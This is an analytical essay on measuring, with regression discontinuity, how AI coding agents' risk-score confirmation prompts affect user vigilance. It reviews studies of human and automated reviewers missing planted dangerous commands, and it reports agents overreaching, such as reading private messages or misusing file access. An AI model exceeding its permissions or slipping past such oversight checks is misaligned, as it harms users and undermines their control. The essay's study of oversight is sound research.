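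The jump of 3 percentage points is the effect of crossing the line, averaged over everyone, including users for whom crossing changes nothing. To get the effect of a prompt, the analyst fits a second pair of lines with the prompt itself as the outcome and divides the first jump by the second:

$$\tau_{\text{fuzzy}}=\frac{15\%-12\%}{85\%-5\%}=\frac{3}{0.80}=3.75 \text{ percentage points}$$

The division works because only some users can account for the jump. The table fills in inspection rates that are consistent with the example.

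| Users | Share | Prompt just below 80 | Prompt just above 80 | Inspection just below | Inspection just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-ask rule | 5% | Yes | Yes | 36% | 36% |
| Always-allow rule | 15% | No | No | 4% | 4% |
| Neither rule | 80% | No | Yes | 12% | 15.75% |
| Everyone | 100% | 5% | 85% | 12% | 15% |

Users with a standing rule behave the same on both sides of the cutoff, so the 3-point jump comes entirely from the other 80 percent, whose rate must have risen by 3.75 points. Statisticians call that 80 percent the compliers. The estimate does not apply to cautious users who always want to be asked or confident users who never do.

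Comparing prompted with unprompted actions just above 80 would overstate the effect of a prompt. In the table, users inspect about 17 percent of later actions after a prompt and 4 percent without one, but most of that 13-point gap reflects who chose the always-allow rule.

To interpret 3.75 as the effect of a prompt, the analyst needs the continuity assumption and three others. One is relevance: crossing the cutoff must clearly change the chance of a prompt. If that chance rose by only 4 points, the same 3-point jump would imply an effect of 75 points, and a 1-point error in the numerator would move the estimate by 25. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a real case where relevance failed. A genetic test gives breast cancer patients a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and guidelines recommend chemotherapy from 26 upwards. Many doctors already prescribed it at 24 or 25, so reaching 26 raised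 the chance of treatment by only 15 points, which was too little to distinguish from random variation among the 65 patients who scored 25 or 26.

The exclusion restriction requires that crossing 80 affect later inspections only through the prompt. It would fail if the agent also showed a red badge on every action that scored 80 or more. If the badge alone raised everyone's inspection rate by 1 point, only 2 points of the 3-point jump would come from the prompt, and the prompt's effect would be 2.5 points instead of 3.75. Cattaneo and colleagues call this assumption untestable, but agent logs allow a partial check. Users with an always-allow rule get no prompt on either side of the cutoff, so a jump in their inspection rate at 80 would mean something else changes there.

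The last assumption, monotonicity, is that crossing the cutoff never removes a prompt. Some companies might violate it by having the agent ask about moderately risky actions and refuse any that score 80 or more. Their users would get a prompt at 79 but not at 80, so their behaviour would enter the calculation with the wrong sign.

The same calculation works for the HIV data, where qualifying for immediate treatment made patients 21 percentage points more likely to start it and 14 points more likely to stay in care. Dividing 14 by 21 gives an estimated effect of starting treatment on staying in care of about 67 points among compliers, with a robust interval from 34 to 100 points. Exclusion is doubtful even here, since a low count might lead a doctor to order more tests, which would bring the patient back to the clinic whether or not they took the drugs.

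### Whole-number scores

Prices are recorded in cents, but a risk score may be a whole number from 0 to 100, as it was under OpenAI's 80-point rule for Codex. With a bandwidth of 10, the line on each side of the cutoff is then fitted to about ten distinct scores, even if the log holds millions of actions. More data make the average at 79 more precise but don't show how the curve behaves between 79 and 80. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest treating a running variable as discrete when it has about 30 values or fewer. A score from 0 to 100 has more than that overall, but only about 20 within the bandwidth.

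For years many economists handled this by clustering standard errors by the value of the running variable, so that all actions with a score of 79 form one cluster. Kolesár and Rothe show that this usually makes the problem worse. In their wage example, they drew thousands of random samples and fitted lines within five years of age 40. Confidence intervals based on standard errors clustered by age contained the true value of zero in about 77 percent of samples, compared with about 95 percent for ordinary intervals. A handful of clusters is too few to measure the noise, so the standard errors come out too small. Clustering by user is still correct, because it reflects how the data arose.

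Kolesár and Rothe's own interval works for whole-number scores without modification, because a limit on curvature also limits how far the outcome curve can bend between 79 and 80. A simpler option is to compare only the actions that scored 79 with those that scored 80, assuming that one point of risk score doesn't itself affect the outcome. Cattaneo and colleagues try both approaches on data from Taiwan, where children's medical visits stop being free at their third birthday and age is recorded in weeks. Fitted lines give a drop of 1.29 visits per 10,000 person-days, and comparing the last week before the birthday with the first week after it gives a drop of 1.36.

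Language models may also use round numbers more often than others. Suppose a reviewer assigns each score from 75 to 84 to 60 actions, except for 80, which it assigns to 400 actions because it uses that score for anything vaguely worrying. These 400 actions have the highest weight and largely determine where the upper line meets the cutoff. If such actions make users more watchful, the estimate shows a jump even if the prompt has no effect. The excess of scores at 80 would also cause the data to fail a density test, even though nobody is trying to avoid or obtain a prompt.

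The analyst can run a donut test, which refits the lines without the values next to the cutoff. In the HIV data, dropping counts of 349, 350 and 351 changed the estimated effect of treatment only from 67 to 59 points. The test requires a stronger assumption with whole-number risk scores. Dropping 79, 80 and 81 leaves a gap from 78 to 82, and the analyst has to assume that the lines stay straight across it.

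### When the reviewer would give a different score next time

A language model that reads the same transcript twice may score an action 78 the first time and 81 the second. If the cutoff lies between those scores, the action would go through without a prompt under the first score and trigger one under the second. This noise is useful because it means chance decided which side of the cutoff some actions fell on.

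The analyst should use the score that the program actually used as the running variable, even though the average of ten new runs would measure risk better. An action that averages 78 may have scored 81 on the day and triggered a prompt, so the probability of a prompt would rise gradually with the average score instead of jumping at the cutoff.

Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, use noise in the recorded score to identify the effect. They assume that each case's score is a hidden true value plus random noise of a known distribution. Their estimator weights the cases on each side of the cutoff so that both sides have nearly the same mix of hidden values. It therefore compares similar cases that fell on different sides by chance, and it does not depend on how smooth the outcome curve is.

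The amount of noise has to be estimated from repeated measurements. For the HIV example, Eckles and colleagues used pairs of CD4 measurements from 553 people. They estimated that qualifying for treatment had an effect of 11 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 21. Fitting lines to data from the same patients gave 16 points, with an interval from 8 to 25. The estimate that relied on noise alone was somewhat less precise in this case.

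Repeat measurements should be much easier to get for an AI reviewer than for a blood test, if the company has kept the transcripts and the exact version of the model. If the difference between the scores from two runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the noise in each run has a standard deviation of about 4 points (5.7 divided by the square root of 2). An action with a true value of 78 would reach 80 in roughly three runs out of ten. Eckles and colleagues show that understating the noise only makes the estimate less precise, so the analyst can safely guess too low. If the score is a count, such as how many of ten reviewers voted to flag the action, the method generally gives a range for the effect instead of a single value, even with unlimited data.

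The method also requires exogenous noise, meaning that among actions with the same true value, the score is unrelated to how the user would behave with or without a prompt. The 80-point rule in Codex probably violated this because the program showed users the score. A user who sees 95 may become more watchful than one who sees 81, even if the difference is only noise. Exogeneity is more plausible when the score is hidden from users.

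### Rules that combine a score and an amount

An agent might ask for confirmation only if a purchase costs more than $100 and its risk score is at least 80. Another might ask if either condition holds. In both cases, the cutoff is a boundary with two edges, and the effect may differ along it. A prompt for a risky $101 purchase could change behaviour more than a prompt for a $900 purchase with a risk score of just 80.

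Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues (2025) study such rules in *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design*, using data from a factory that makes light-emitting diodes, where decisions about a batch depend on several quality measures. Analysts often merge the measures into one number, such as the distance to the nearest edge. For a shopping agent, they would have to decide how many dollars are worth one point of risk, and that choice would affect which purchases count as close to the edge. Schwarz and colleagues warn that the merged number is harder to interpret and can make cases seem to break the rule when they don't.

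When prompts depend on both a score cutoff of 80 and a purchase cutoff of $100, it is better to study one cutoff at a time and leave out the cases it cannot affect. If a prompt requires both conditions, a $60 purchase never triggers one, whatever its score, so the analyst should estimate the jump at 80 using only purchases above $100. If either condition is enough, every purchase above $100 triggers a prompt, so the analyst should estimate that jump using only purchases of $100 or less.

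Leaving those cases out can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose that both conditions are necessary and that 40 percent of purchases near a score of 80 cost more than $100. An analyst who ignores the price sees the chance of a prompt rise from 0 to 40 percent and has to divide the jump in the outcome by 0.4. If outcomes are equally noisy at all prices, the standard error is about 58 percent larger than it would be using only the expensive purchases, even though they make up less than half the data.

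The same reasoning applies to users with always-ask and always-allow rules. If the log records these rules, the analyst can drop both groups, and the fuzzy example becomes a sharp one with a jump from 12 to 15.75 percent. The log must show the rule in force before the action. A user who adds an always-allow rule because a prompt annoyed them should stay in the data for that prompt.

### Routine checks

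Besides the density test, analysts normally check covariate balance by looking for jumps in variables the prompt cannot have changed. They repeat the whole procedure for each covariate and choose a separate bandwidth each time, because each covariate has its own curve. In the HIV data, Cattaneo and colleagues tested 18 characteristics, and the smallest p-value was 0.07, about what chance would produce in 18 tests. In the chemotherapy data, tumour size already differed between patients who scored 25 and those who scored 26, so the design failed. Adding covariates to the regression can make a sound estimate more precise, but it cannot fix a design that fails this check.

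Placebo cutoffs are values at which the outcome should not jump. The analyst tests for a jump at 70 using only actions scored below 80, and for one at 90 using only actions scored 80 or above, so that the real effect at 80 does not distort either estimate. When a language model assigns the scores, 70 and 90 are especially good choices because, like 80, they are round numbers. A jump at 70, where no prompt begins, would suggest that actions given round scores differ in kind from other actions, and that this difference causes part of the jump at 80.

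Another placebo test looks for a jump at the cutoff in data from before the rule took effect. Before 2003, the cost of care for children in Taiwan did not rise at the third birthday, and the same comparison of adjacent weeks shows no clear change in visits. A company that scores actions for a few weeks before it switches the prompts on would have the data for such a test.

Analysts also check whether the estimate changes when they widen or narrow the bandwidth or fit curves instead of straight lines. In the freeCodeCamp data, adding curvature moves the estimate only from 5.5 to 5.7 points. In a fuzzy design, they check that the chance of a prompt jumps clearly within the bandwidth they use, because the full data can make the jump look stronger than it is.

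Statistical checks may miss other rules that start at the same value. The freeCodeCamp tutorial gives the examples of a different logging level, a separate screen design and a new retry policy. At a score of 80, an agent might also switch to a slower model or save a backup before it acts. To find such rules, the analyst has to read the code and settings that were in force when the data were recorded and look for every use of 80.

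## Does a jump show that users take more risk because they feel protected?

A jump alone cannot show this. Even if only the prompt changes at the cutoff, it can affect users in several ways at once. The effect closest to Peltzman's argument is that people who know they have a safeguard become less careful in general, and this produces no jump.

### Four effects of a safeguard

The invented coding agent from earlier asks for confirmation when an action's risk score reaches 80. The simplest effect of asking is that the user can stop the action. If the agent proposes to delete a folder and the user declines, the folder is kept. Harm falls even if the user is no more careful than before, so less harm above the cutoff is not evidence of more care.

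The prompt may also draw the user's attention back to the agent. Someone who was reading email stops to read the command and perhaps keeps watching for a few minutes. This helps only if the user can tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

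Users who expect the agent to ask about anything dangerous may take the absence of a prompt as a sign of safety, even though an action that scores 79, just below the cutoff, is about as risky as one that scores 80. But the absence of a prompt does not reassure everyone. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised agents that mostly ran whole tasks before asking for confirmation. Six of them said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to check.

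Finally, in the broadest form of risk compensation, knowing that a safeguard exists may make users less careful with every action, whatever its score. A user whose action scored 79 is often the same person as one whose action scored 81, and even when they are different people, both know about the safeguard equally well.

### Why the general fall in care cancels out

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the outcome is again the share of the agent's next ten unprompted actions that the user inspects. Before the company introduced prompts, it was already scoring actions, and users inspected 30 percent of the actions that followed a score near 80. Now they inspect 10 percent after a score just below 80 and 12 percent after a score just above it. The regression discontinuity estimate is 2 percentage points. An analyst who reports only that number would conclude that the safeguard makes users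 slightly more careful, although they now check less than half as much as before.

Write *b* for the inspection rate before the safeguard and *g* for the general fall in care. Let *s* be the further fall after an action passes without a prompt, and *a* the rise after the user sees one. Then

$$\text{below}=b-g-s=10\%,\qquad \text{above}=b-g+a=12\%$$

$$\text{above}-\text{below}=a+s=2\ \text{percentage points}$$

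Both *b* and *g* drop out of the subtraction. With a starting rate of 30 percent, the general fall is between 18 and 20 points, provided that *a* and *s* are not negative and nothing else changed in the meantime. If users had inspected only 11 percent of actions before the safeguard, the general fall would be at most 1 point, but the jump would still be 2 points.

The jump cannot separate *a* from *s* either. It would be the same if prompts made users more watchful (*a* is 2 and *s* is zero) or if prompts had no effect on watchfulness and users relaxed when the agent stayed silent (*a* is zero and *s* is 2). Also, *s* captures only part of the reassurance users take from silence. The ten later actions pass without a prompt on both sides of the cutoff, so any comfort users take from those silences belongs to *g* and cancels out too.

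A negative jump would be more suggestive of risk compensation. Suppose users inspected 10 percent of later actions after a score just below 80 and 7 percent after a score just above it. Seeing a prompt may have convinced them that the safeguard works. That would be a form of risk compensation that the design can detect, but users may also have grown tired of prompts. Fatigue would not easily explain a drop after a user's first prompt, so the analyst should estimate the jump separately for first prompts if there are enough of them.

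To measure the general fall in care, the analyst needs a comparison with people who do not have the safeguard. An analyst who uses the rate from before the prompts could mistake other causes of the decline, such as growing experience, for an effect of the safeguard. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Users who were equally experienced but got the prompts later would make a better comparison. Changing the cutoff would only partly help, because users would still know that the agent has one.

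### Choosing an outcome

The analyst should leave the prompted action out of the outcome. A prompt shows the user the command and requires an answer, so a jump in attention to that action is part of the treatment. If users inspect 60 percent of prompted actions in the example, including them raises the average above the cutoff from 12 to about 16 percent. The jump grows from 2 points to 6.4, and more than two thirds of it comes from the prompted actions. Approval rates can't serve as the outcome either, because users don't approve or refuse anything below the cutoff.

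Harm is a poor measure of how careful users are because it also depends on what the safeguard blocks. Anthropic re-graded Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The rate could be lower in auto mode because the automated reviewer blocked harmful actions, even if users paid less attention, or because different kinds of people chose each mode.

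Four outcomes after the prompted action can still provide evidence about risk compensation. The table gives the jump each effect would cause, calculated as the value just above the cutoff minus the value just below it.

| Effect | Inspection of later unprompted actions | Size of the next delegated task | Interruptions | New always-allow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stop prevents an action | No direct effect | Either way, since a cancelled action leaves work undone | Fewer, if declining replaces an interruption | No direct effect |
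| The prompt makes the user look | Higher | Smaller | More | Fewer |
| Users take silence as a sign of safety | Higher, because it falls below the cutoff | Smaller, because it grows below the cutoff | More, because they fall below the cutoff | Fewer, if reassured users below the cutoff add rules |
| Knowing about the safeguard lowers care everywhere | No jump, lower on both sides | No jump, larger on both sides | No jump, fewer on both sides | No jump, more on both sides |

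Each outcome should move in the same direction under the second effect as under the third, so measuring more outcomes does not separate the two. It does help in interpreting a jump in the opposite direction. If users inspect less after a prompt and also delegate larger tasks, they probably feel protected, but if task size stays the same, fatigue is at least as likely.

Inspection is the most direct measure, but it has to come from telemetry because self-reports can overstate it. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond when an agent deceives them, 75.9 percent of users said they checked the agent's work, but one explained that he looked only for simple syntax errors. Logs can also overstate inspection, though less, because a user can open a file without reading it. The analyst also has to check that users on both sides of the threshold are equally likely to have ten later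 actions to inspect, since someone who declines a command may end the session.

Asking users how much they trust a system can't replace measuring how cautious they are. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers as less consistently correct once risk warnings were added, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant. The study compared two periods, so something other than the warnings may explain the change in ratings. Still, the results suggest that people can become warier of individual answers without trusting the system much less.

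The analyst could measure the size of the next task by the number of files the user lets the agent access or, for a shopping agent, by the budget the user gives it. The time the agent spends working is a weaker measure because it also depends on the model. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled from October 2025 to January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but notes that more capable models can finish the same work faster while users attempt harder tasks. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a few very long turns could also dominate an average.

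Interruptions are even harder to interpret. In the same data, new users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, even though experienced users let it run without approval more often. Anthropic suggests that people who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong. Users who interrupt more can therefore be checking less in advance. Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

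Always-allow rules matter because they also apply to later actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, warn that such rules reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. Many agents offer the rule as a button inside the prompt, so the number of new rules will jump at the cutoff simply because only prompted users see the button. The analyst should count only rules that users add later in their settings, though users may add even those out of annoyance rather than because they feel safe.

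### How well people review prompts

If permission prompts make users look at what they are approving, users should catch dangerous commands. Anthropic tested this in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

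Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. The automated reviewer behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers approved, testers refused 6 that it allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's block rate did not change with session length.

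These results suggest that prompts often fail to make people look closely enough, or at all. They do not show risk compensation, because the study had no group without prompts. Fatigue alone could explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. The fall may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked through quickly were more likely to get there. To measure the effect of feeling protected, Anthropic could have told half of the testers that an automated reviewer would also check each command, then compared how many dangerous commands each half approved.

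Testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a weak guide to how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why auto mode would become the default. An outside team might have chosen commands that were subtler or harder for the reviewer to recognise. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirmations and that auto mode is better than constant approval. But Willison (2026) pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11 percent of the planted commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of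 Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### Approval rates and standing permissions

Outside the test, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the same announcement. In March, Anthropic had put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99.9 percent. The tester study is more informative because the vendor knew which command was dangerous.

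Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3 percent of permission requests, so they do not approve everything automatically. The difference between the two rates may reflect the kind of question as much as the amount of attention, because people can reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, which is a much more common reason to say no than danger.

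Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. In all, 62 percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

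These figures fit either fatigue or misplaced confidence. Zhong and colleagues found that 80 of the 290 reports they collected involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and they blame frequent, uninformative prompts for that choice. Public reports come mostly from people who had something go wrong, so they cannot show how risky the choice is.

People who work in auto mode rarely judge individual commands, except when repeated blocks return them to manual approval. Otherwise, their only cue is the absence of a prompt. For these users, the effects of seeing no prompt and of knowing about the safeguard matter more than whether prompts make people look, and no one has measured either effect at a cutoff.

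### An experiment with user-written rules

Feeling protected might also make people approve requests more often when a prompt does appear. Data in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) seem to show this. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

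One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group set standing rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts about overreach | Approved when prompted | All overreach that went through |
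|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 34 | 238 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model first, then participant | 44 | 308 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules first | 35 | 199 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Yan warns that the approval rates are not causal estimates, so they do not show that people who had written their own rules approved more because they felt safe. The first two groups saw a prompt for every case of overreach, but the rule-writers saw prompts only for the cases they had set to "ask". Of the 35 rule-writers, 10 chose "never" for private information, so the agent never asked them about reading private messages. Of the 23 who did get that prompt, 17 (74 percent) approved, compared with 35 percent in the group that decided everything. When automatic blocks and approvals are included, the agent read the messages for 54 percent of all rule-writers, which cuts the gap from 39 points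 to 19.

Selection does not explain the whole gap, though. In the last column, which covers all seven cases for every participant, the rule-writers still let through 20 percentage points more than the group that decided every action. Yan assigned participants to the three groups at random but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. In the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap was 25 points (interval about 10 to 40). This is reasonable evidence that the rule-writing design as a whole gave weaker protection, but it does not show why, because the designs differed in several ways.

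The questionnaire does not support the explanation that people felt protected. Participants in all three groups reported high control, and the rule-writers' ratings did not differ reliably from the others'. But a few questions at the end of a session of about 11 minutes could easily miss a modest difference, and the participants had no money or messages of their own at stake.

Comparing the first two groups avoids the selection problem, because both saw every case of overreach. Approval was slightly higher when a model had already removed many of the routine prompts (46.1 against 40.3 percent), although one might expect people to take the remaining prompts more seriously. The groups are too small for a difference of that size to mean much.

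### What people say about feeling protected

The evidence closest to risk compensation is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 55.1 percent said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, and 82.2 percent when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention because they relied on the sandbox.

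These answers describe the fourth effect well, but they are self-reported, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong views about permissions. Another 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues attribute reduced care mainly to familiarity and think the true share is probably higher. As with the usage data, a decline in care that begins after a company adds a safeguard may have little to do with the safeguard.

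Users who check less because the agent cannot reach anything valuable may also be acting sensibly. Taking less care is a problem if it does more harm than the protection prevents, and this can differ by type of error.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands and makes 100 quiet mistakes, such as putting a wrong figure in a report, and users catch whatever they inspect. Before the safeguard, users inspect 30 percent of everything, so they miss 70 dangerous commands and 70 quiet mistakes. With the safeguard, confirmation prompts stop 80 of the dangerous commands, and users inspect only 10 percent of the rest, so 18 dangerous commands and 90 quiet mistakes get through. The total falls from 140 to 108, but users miss 20 more quiet mistakes, much as Peltzman expected safer cars to shift deaths from drivers to pedestrians. To detect that increase, the analyst would have to record mistakes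 in actions with risk scores far below 80, where the agent never asks for confirmation.

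## What have studies of similar automated thresholds found?

No published study appears to have used a regression discontinuity on an AI agent's confirmation prompts, risk scores or spending caps. The evidence on how such thresholds affect people comes from other systems in which software scores every case and acts when the score crosses a fixed value. Three field studies cover comments on Facebook, edits on Wikipedia and patients in a hospital.

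The 2026 freeCodeCamp tutorial on language-model confidence scores demonstrates the method on 50,000 synthetic users. It adds no evidence, because its author built the effect that the analysis recovers into the data. Its check for manipulation would also miss small moves across the 0.85 cutoff, because it counts queries in bins 0.02 wide and one bin runs from 0.84 to 0.86. If users lowered their scores from 0.855 to 0.845 to get the better model, the count in that bin would not change.

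### Deleting a comment and hiding one

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million public Facebook comments that 1.3 million adult users in the United States wrote in English from June to August 2022. A Facebook classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above a first cutoff, Facebook hides the comment, and other people see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. Above a second, higher cutoff, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the writer. A writer who has broken the rules once in the recent past also cannot post for a day.

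Both cutoffs give a fuzzy design, because users can report a comment that scored too low and other systems can exempt one that scored high enough. The main outcome is how many of a user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted, which stands in for rule-breaking. For users with no recent violation, deletion had these effects, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Days followed | Users | Later comments hidden or deleted | All later comments and posts |
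|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 162,149 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) |
| 14 | 112,793 | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) |
| 21 | 84,592 | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) |
| 28 | 60,175 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) |

Users just below the deletion cutoff wrote an average of 13 comments each in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user. Deletion therefore cut rule-breaking by about half and posting by about a third. Part of the drop in rule-breaking came from users posting less. If the rate of violations per comment had stayed the same, the drop in posting alone would account for about 0.08 of the 0.117 reduction in violations per user.

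Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on rule-breaking lasted while the effect on posting faded. The counts in the table are cumulative, though, which makes both claims less certain. If deletion had kept preventing 0.117 violations every week, the total after four weeks would be about 0.47, but the estimate is 0.19, so most of the benefit seems to come in the first week or two. The interval for posting at 28 days is too wide to tell whether users returned to their old habits. The rows also cover different users, probably because only comments from the middle of the three months have enough data before and after them for the longer windows.

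Hiding a comment had almost no effect on later violations. Over seven days, it changed their number by 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) among 723,278 users with no recent violation. The interval rules out a reduction larger than about a tenth of what deletion achieved, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. Hiding may have less effect because Facebook sends a warning only when it deletes a comment, and a user may never notice that a comment is hidden. The two cutoffs also catch different comments, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hiding might have a stronger effect at a higher score. They also point out that comments just below the deletion cutoff are already hidden, so the deletion estimate compares deleting with hiding and may understate the effect of deleting compared with doing nothing.

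Among users with a recent violation, deletion reduced later violations by 0.277 over 28 days (interval −0.483 to −0.072). The 21-day interval includes zero, as do all four intervals for posting.

Deletion also affected people other than the writer. In threads that had 20 comments or fewer at the time, it prevented 0.95 later violations (0.30 to 1.59), compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the cutoff. Excluding the original writer, the figure was 0.88 (0.22 to 1.53). Fear of punishment can't explain this change, because other readers saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, but they probably had less to react to. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

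The routine checks support the design. The number of comments does not jump at either cutoff, and none of the 48 placebo estimates, which measure the same outcomes before the comment, differs significantly from zero. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier research on a Reddit forum where human moderators removed comments.

The main difference with agents is who produced the action that crossed the threshold. Facebook warns people about comments they wrote themselves, but when Codex denied a command that scored 80, the agent had proposed the command and the denial protected the user. Deterrence is unlikely to work the same way on someone who has done nothing wrong, so the Facebook result is not evidence against risk compensation. Facebook users also do not see their scores, whereas Codex showed its users the score of each reviewed action. The contrast between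 deletion and hiding may carry over. If people change their behaviour only when they notice an intervention, a denial that the agent handles without alerting its user may affect that user far less than a prompt.

### Using each person's first case near the cutoff

A Facebook user who writes hundreds of comments may come close to a cutoff many times. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues kept only each user's first comment in the study period that scored within 0.05 of the cutoff. That comment's score determined which side of the cutoff the user was on, and everything the user did in the next 7, 14, 21 or 28 days counted toward the outcome. For threads, they likewise used the first comment near the cutoff in each one.

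The procedure would suit a coding agent that asks for confirmation at a risk score of 80. Suppose the analyst looks for actions that score from 75 to 84, and one user's actions score 20, 76, 81, 12 and 95, in that order. The first action in the range scored 76, so the analyst places this user on the untreated side and treats the prompts at 81 and 95 as part of what happened afterward.

This gives each user one row, so heavy users count no more than light ones and the analyst does not need to cluster by user. It also means the prompt under study cannot have influenced the score that triggered it.

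Many users on the untreated side of the threshold get a prompt soon afterwards, so the estimate measures only the effect of getting a prompt at the first borderline action when later prompts arrive as usual. That effect may be much smaller than the effect of having prompts at all.

A user's "first" borderline action is the first only within the chosen score range and period. A user whose first borderline action scored 76 may have had a prompt at 95 the day before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with some of this history by analysing users with a recent violation separately. An analyst studying an agent could start from each user's first day with the product, or leave out everyone who had already seen a prompt. Both choices depend only on what happened before the borderline action, so neither makes the two sides of the threshold less comparable.

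The range has to stay fixed as well. With a range of 78 to 82, the example user's first borderline action would be the one that scored 81, and the user would move to the treated side. Changing the range therefore replaces some cases with others, rather than only adding or removing cases. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues kept the range at 0.05 and varied only the bandwidth within it.

The Facebook numbers illustrate a problem with measuring outcomes over a window of days. If a prompt makes people use the agent less, they will inspect fewer actions and cause fewer accidents that week, whatever their attitude to risk. Measuring outcomes over a fixed number of later actions, such as the next ten, avoids most of this problem but loses users who stop sooner. When Facebook suspended users for a day, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded the suspension from the window because those users couldn't post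 and so couldn't break the rules.

Few companies could match the study's precision. With 1 percent as many users, about 1,600, the seven-day interval for violations would be ten times as wide, or about 0.34 on either side of the estimate. That margin is larger than the average of 0.23 violations that deletion could reduce. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and a study of agent prompts would probably also need someone inside the company involved.

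### Flags that tell a reviewer where to look

Ordinary editors do most of the moderation on Wikipedia by checking recent changes and undoing, or reverting, the bad ones. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studies a tool that helps them choose which edits to check. The tool ran on 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. It uses a machine-learning system called ORES, which gives each edit a score from 0 to 1, the predicted probability that the edit does damage. The tool has three score cutoffs, and above each one it adds a coloured mark to the edit in the list of changes.

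The cutoffs differed between editions and changed over time, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs and old settings to work out which ones applied to each edit. They then compared edits within 0.03 of a cutoff on whether another editor reverted them within 48 hours. The table gives their estimates for the English edition as 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. They fitted the models to a weighted sample of the edits counted in the second column.

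| Flag | Edits near the cutoff, all editions | Reverted, just below | Reverted, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | 14.2 million | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 2.3 million | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 0.4 million | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The middle flag raised the chance of a revert by about 22 percentage points, and the lowest flag raised it by about 12. The estimate for the highest flag is less reliable because bots on some language editions revert edits at the same cutoff. Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu (2022) later found that the effects vary between editions.

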